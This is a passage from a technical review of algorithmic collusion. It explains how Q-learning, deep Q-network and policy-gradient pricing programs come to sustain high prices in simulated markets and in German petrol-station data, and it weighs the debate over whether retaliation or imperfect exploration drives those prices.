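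A better test is to freeze both learners' values once they are cooperating, force one learner to defect once, and watch how the other responds. A stateless partner's two action values can't change, so it keeps cooperating, and the deviator gains 0.5 in the running example. A partner using win-stay, lose-shift defects in the next round, and at δ = 0.9 the deviator loses more from this than it gained by defecting.

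If the learners continue to update during the test, a stateless partner may appear to retaliate, but how soon it does so depends on how close its two estimates are. Player 2 switched to defection after one exploitation because its Q(D) was 0.97. If its Q(D) had been 0, with the same α = 0.1 and δ = 0, it would have switched only after 18 exploitations in a row. A partner using win-stay, lose-shift defects after the first exploitation, unless the update changes its strategy.

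The test identifies the learned strategy, and a learner with memory does not necessarily retaliate. Some of Kasberger and colleagues' learners with memory settled on always cooperating, and they would not respond to a defection, just as a stateless learner does not. Both mechanisms can also contribute to the same outcome. Asker and colleagues gave their sellers memory and a stake in future profit, and found that synchronous learners then also priced above the competitive level, though well below asynchronous ones. From a comparison with learners without memory, they concluded that much of the price increase was unrelated to punishment.

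## Neural-network learners, simulated markets and deployed pricing software

Most of the learners described so far chose between two actions and kept their estimates in a small table. A seller can charge many prices, and a table with a row for every market situation soon becomes too large to fill. Larger programs therefore use a neural network to estimate values for situations that have rarely come up. The larger number of actions and the use of a neural network could both affect whether two learners come to cooperate.

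### A neural network in place of the table

A deep Q-network takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Bertrand and colleagues trained a small one, with 32 hidden units, on the same payoffs as their tabular learners. The network first played a random opponent, against which defection is always the better action. It then played against itself while the exploration rate (ε in this report's notation) fell from 1 to 0.02.

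After this initial training the network defected in every state. In self-play it began to cooperate after CD, and later after DD and CC. Around iteration 6,000 it went back to defecting after CD, which completed win-stay, lose-shift. The experiment consisted of five runs. The paper's text and its list of settings give different values for the length of the initial training (500 or 600 iterations) and the discount factor δ (0.6 or 0.8), but win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium at either value of δ.

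The network reached the strategy that the theorem for tables predicts, but through a different sequence of policies. In the proof, the players first change their action after DD and then after CC, and they always defect after CD. This is possible with a table because each update changes a single entry. A network's weights affect its estimates for several states at once, so learning about one state can change its behaviour in another.

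Deep Q-networks also train on a store of past rounds, which could weaken the mechanism behind the proof. Replaying old rounds of cooperation would keep correcting the outdated estimate that leads tabular learners out of mutual defection. Han (2021) found in *Understanding algorithmic collusion* that replaying past experience in random order brought simulated prices close to the competitive level, and favouring the latest experience restored high prices. Bertrand and colleagues' network cooperated even though its store could hold a million rounds, so replay does not always prevent cooperation.

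The more serious limitation is that one network played both sides, so the players' strategies could not diverge, as they can when each learner has its own table.

### Independent policy-gradient learners

A policy-gradient learner stores a probability of cooperating in each state and adjusts it to raise its expected reward. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that two such learners with separate policies mostly defected in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

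The running example suggests why. Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time in every state. Neither retaliates, so cooperating costs a player 0.35 per round on average and brings no later benefit. If p is the probability of cooperating in some state, a gradient step changes the log-odds of cooperating there, log[p/(1 − p)], in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (value of cooperating − value of defecting).

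The second factor is negative, so both players cooperate less and less. The first factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so learning slows almost to a halt near mutual defection. An outdated estimate of the value of cooperating can lead a Q-learner out of mutual defection, but an exact policy gradient evaluates both actions against the partner's current behaviour, so defection still has the higher value.

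As a remedy, Foerster and colleagues proposed a learner that accounts for how its own choices will change the other player's next update. Two such learners mostly cooperated, using a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

Ordinary policy-gradient learners can learn to collude in other games, so the defection that Foerster and colleagues observed is not a general property of policy-gradient learning. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Frick in which actor-critic learners, which adjust a policy and a value estimate together, learned to collude much faster than Q-learners in simulated pricing. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) derives the conditions under which policy-updating learners settle on the competitive outcome in a game where firms choose quantities, and finds that the information in the state plays an important part.

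### From two actions to fifteen prices

The best-known simulation of a pricing game is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit, and choose simultaneously from 15 prices. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92.

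Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. This sets P = 0 and R = 1, so we can compare the market with the running example. If one seller cuts its price from the monopoly level to the most profitable level, about 1.66, while the other keeps the monopoly price, the first earns a rescaled profit of 1.65 for the round and the second earns −0.20. The corresponding payoffs in the running example are T = 1.5 and S = −0.2. The threat of permanent competition deters the price cut if δ exceeds 0.65/1.65, or 0.39, consistent with the paper's figure of about 40%.

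Each Q-learner's state is the pair of prices from the previous round. This gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries, compared with eight entries in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The discount factor is 0.95, and the exploration rate starts at 1 and declines exponentially. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs for each. A run ended when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

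The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across all combinations. The table shows how the runs ended for one combination, with α = 0.15 and a schedule under which random moves alone try each entry about 20 times.

| Final behaviour | Share of runs | Profit gain | Runs in which both sellers' strategies were best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the same constant price | 28% | 87% | 69% |
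| Constant but different prices | 37% | 86% | 66% |
| A cycle of two rounds | 24% | 85% | 29% |
| A longer cycle | 12% | 79% | 3% |

The last column counts only the states that the sellers reached. Over all runs, the sellers played best replies in those states about half the time, and their average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2%. But they almost never had best replies in all 225 states, so their strategies were rarely subgame perfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a win-stay, lose-shift pair is subgame perfect whenever it is an equilibrium.

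When one seller cut its price, the other typically responded by lowering its own for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This resembles a longer version of win-stay, lose-shift. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) used a market simple enough to read off the learned strategies and found that the most successful Q-learners used win-stay, lose-shift. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that trading programs in a simulated financial market also sustained collusive profits, partly through strategies in which a price movement triggers punishment.

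Lower discount factors reduced the profit gain, as expected from the equilibrium calculations. At δ = 0.35, where even permanent punishment cannot sustain the monopoly price, the gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the price grid, which does not contain the exact competitive price.

Learning was slow, however. With mid-range settings, the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, cite 15 minutes as the interval between automated price updates on Amazon. At that pace, 850,000 rounds would take about 24 years. Calvano and colleagues present their simulations as a proof of concept and leave the time scale open.

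### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same time, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and a learner sees only its competitor's current price. It can still retaliate against a price cut, because the cut is still visible when its turn comes.

The sellers produce identical products at no cost, and the cheaper one serves the whole market. If both charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period. Klein's competitive benchmark is a price cycle in which the sellers undercut each other one step at a time until the price reaches zero, and then one of them raises it again. With seven possible prices, each seller earns 0.061 per period on average over this cycle. The benchmark is easier to exceed than Klein intended, because sellers who both charged the lowest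 price above cost would each earn 0.069.

With few possible prices, the learners often settled on a constant high price and punished price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they gradually undercut each other and then suddenly raised prices. Average prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level, but the strategies were generally not best replies to each other. The number of possible prices therefore affected both the amount and the kind of cooperation. A constant price with retaliation resembles cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a price cycle has no close counterpart among the equilibria of the two-action game.

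### Is the punishment real?

Exploration faded in both studies, and critics argue that this produced the high prices. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that operate batteries, buying and selling electricity at market prices. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated strategies.

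Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, directly challenges Calvano and colleagues' interpretation. Learners form their first estimates while their competitors are also experimenting, so the estimates can be badly wrong once everyone stops. Learners then don't correct their errors about prices they don't try. Lambin argues that this process produces both the high prices and the apparent punishment, and that the punishment does not cause the high prices.

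For example, suppose two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market have no memory and care only about the current round. While one charges random prices, the most profitable of the 15 possible prices for the other is 1.58, with an average profit of 0.314. That price is already about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Now suppose both sellers stop experimenting. If both charge 1.58, each earns only 0.27, so its estimate for that price falls and it switches to another. If both then happen to charge 1.85, each earns 0.33, which is more than its estimate for any other price, so both stay there. Either seller could earn 0.38 by cutting its price to 1.62, but its estimate for that price is still 0.31, formed when its competitor was charging random prices. Prices stay high without any threat of retaliation, because neither seller's estimates reflect what it would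 now earn by undercutting. The mechanism resembles the coupling of memoryless learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Lambin acknowledges.

A seller would discover the gain by experimenting a few times after its competitor had settled. If both sellers reduce their exploration at the same rate, they may run too few of these experiments.

#### The reply from random exploration

Calvano and colleagues' 2023 note, which predates Lambin's paper, responds to Asker and colleagues' finding of high prices among sellers without memory. It distinguishes genuine collusion, which depends on retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which the learners have simply missed a chance to earn more.

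The note compares optimistic initialisation, under which a learner may never return to a price it has abandoned, with random exploration that fades over time. The sellers' products are identical, each unit costs 1, and customers pay at most 2.

| Sellers | Optimistic initialisation | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Prices well above cost | Almost always 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
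| One round of memory, δ near 0 | Prices well above cost | Competitive prices |
| One round of memory, high δ | High prices | Over 80% of monopoly profit, with punishment of price cuts |

In these simulations, sellers without memory or concern for the future did not reach the high prices that other sellers reached under random exploration, which suggests that wrong estimates alone do not explain those prices.

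But the error is unusually easy to discover in this market. When products are identical, a seller that undercuts by one step takes all the customers and nearly doubles its profit. In the 2020 market, the best price cut in the example above raises profit by only 15%, from 0.33 to 0.38. A learner with an outdated estimate could miss a gain of that size for much longer.

The note's exploration schedule raises another doubt about its result with memory. If the printed figure is correct, exploration fades 100 times as fast as in the 2020 baseline. A memoryless seller would still try each price at random more than 150 times. The memory-one table is larger, and random moves alone would reach each entry only about 0.2 times on average, so many of its estimates would have been corrected little. The memoryless result is therefore stronger evidence than the result with memory.

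Lambin also reports that sellers without memory reach high prices in the 2020 market. In what looks like the same simulation, Calvano and colleagues had found only modest gains, little more than the price grid would produce. A difference in how long the sellers explored could explain the disagreement, since Lambin used a simplified exploration procedure to analyse the mechanism.

#### The reply from constant exploration

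Learners can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if exploration does not fade. Cooperation can dominate in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations with constant exploration, and it persisted in Kasberger and colleagues' most favourable games when the exploration rate never fell below 5%.

These results address only part of Lambin's criticism. Both learners still explore at the same time, and a table of eight entries is far easier to keep accurate than one of 3,375. The results therefore do not show how much of the profit gain in the larger market comes from retaliation.

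### German petrol stations

Field data can show whether pricing software raises prices in practice. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption dates from changes in how each station set its prices.

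A station may adopt the software for reasons that also affect its margin, such as a change in local demand, so the study corrects for this when comparing adopters with other stations. According to Klein's account of the 2020 working version, margins rose at stations that faced competition, and by 28% on average where two competing stations had both adopted. The increase appeared gradually. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the published version found higher margins only where several competitors used the software.

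This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because better forecasting should also help a station whose competitor has not adopted the software. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The gradual increase would also be expected from programs that were learning, although managers could have been adjusting their settings over the same period.

The study cannot identify the algorithm, because the researchers saw prices and not the software. Nor can it identify the mechanism. Klein's survey of the literature describes several ways in which software can raise prices without learning to retaliate:

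- Two programs may experiment in step with each other and so fail to discover that undercutting pays, as in work by Hansen, Misra and Pai.
- One seller's software may reprice more often than the other's. Brown and MacKay show that the slower seller then has a reason to charge more, because it expects the faster one to respond.
- An outside supplier may design its program knowing that competing sellers will both use it, a case that Harrington analyses.

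Each of these could raise margins at competing stations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to examine the program itself or run an experiment that changed one station's price and recorded the response. Calvano and colleagues likewise note that field studies typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices.

### Would a designer choose settings that cooperate?

In most simulations, the researcher gives both learners the same settings. Competing firms choose their own, and a firm might earn more by choosing different ones. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* models a contest between two designers, who each choose from ten possible values for each of α, ε and δ. Each designer has 1,000 options, so there are a million combinations.

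For each combination, two Q-learners played a pricing game 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. They chose from seven prices and saw only the competitor's last price. A designer's payoff was the average profit over all rounds, so profit lost to exploration reduced it. The only equilibrium was for both designers to choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.28 and δ = 0.22. The resulting prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

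The designers wanted more profit over 40,000 rounds, but the discount factor that worked best for them was low, giving little weight to the next round. In the running example, δ = 0.22 is too low for either win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger to be an equilibrium.

The two learners' joint profit was highest when their settings differed. One explored often, learned fast and had a high discount factor, while the other explored little, learned slowly and had a low discount factor. The second learner earned more. The paper concludes that highly collusive pricing requires designers to coordinate their settings, which it calls "algorithm orchestration" and regards as explicit collusion.

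That conclusion depends on how the designers measure success. When designers judged learners by their final strategies and ignored profit during learning, the equilibrium moved to δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.44. According to the paper, fading exploration is a poor choice for a designer, but the simulations did not test this because all 1,000 options kept exploration constant.

*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) found a similar conflict between individual and common interests in route choice. The travellers as a group did best when every learner had a learning rate of about 0.6. But if all the others used 0.6, a single designer did best with about 0.01.

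Luo and colleagues found a less reassuring result for sellers that train their programs before using them. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, then grouped the strategies by how well they cooperated with their training partner and how well they resisted exploitation. Each seller chose one of these groups, or a random starting Q-table, together with a learning rate. Its program then competed against an unfamiliar opponent for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes.

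When both sellers had a cost of 1, prices were still high when each seller's choice was the best reply to the other's. In one such equilibrium, both sellers chose strategies that had colluded in training but were open to exploitation, paired them with a high learning rate, and had a profit gain of about 70%. In another, the sellers mixed several options and had a profit gain of about 50%. Large language models, which adapted to the record of earlier play, also had at least one high-price equilibrium.

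The two studies gave designers different choices. Luo and colleagues fixed the discount factor at 0.95, so their sellers could not choose the short-sighted learners that led to competition in the other study. They also ignored the cost of training, and their programs had already learned to charge high prices with a partner that used the same settings. In the other study, every learner started from scratch, and its losses from mistakes counted.

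Small changes also reduced collusion in Luo and colleagues' market. The profit gain fell when both sellers' costs dropped to 0.8, apparently because undercutting became more attractive. High prices did not last when one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The lower-cost seller chose a competitive strategy and barely changed it. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of about 76% with an even larger cost difference, but their two learners shared the same settings.

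Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats between their trained pairs, meaning punishments that are in the punishing seller's own interest. This is consistent with Calvano and colleagues' finding that sellers rarely had best replies in every state. Even where self-interested designers would choose programs that keep prices high, those prices may not be sustained by the kind of retaliation that makes win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
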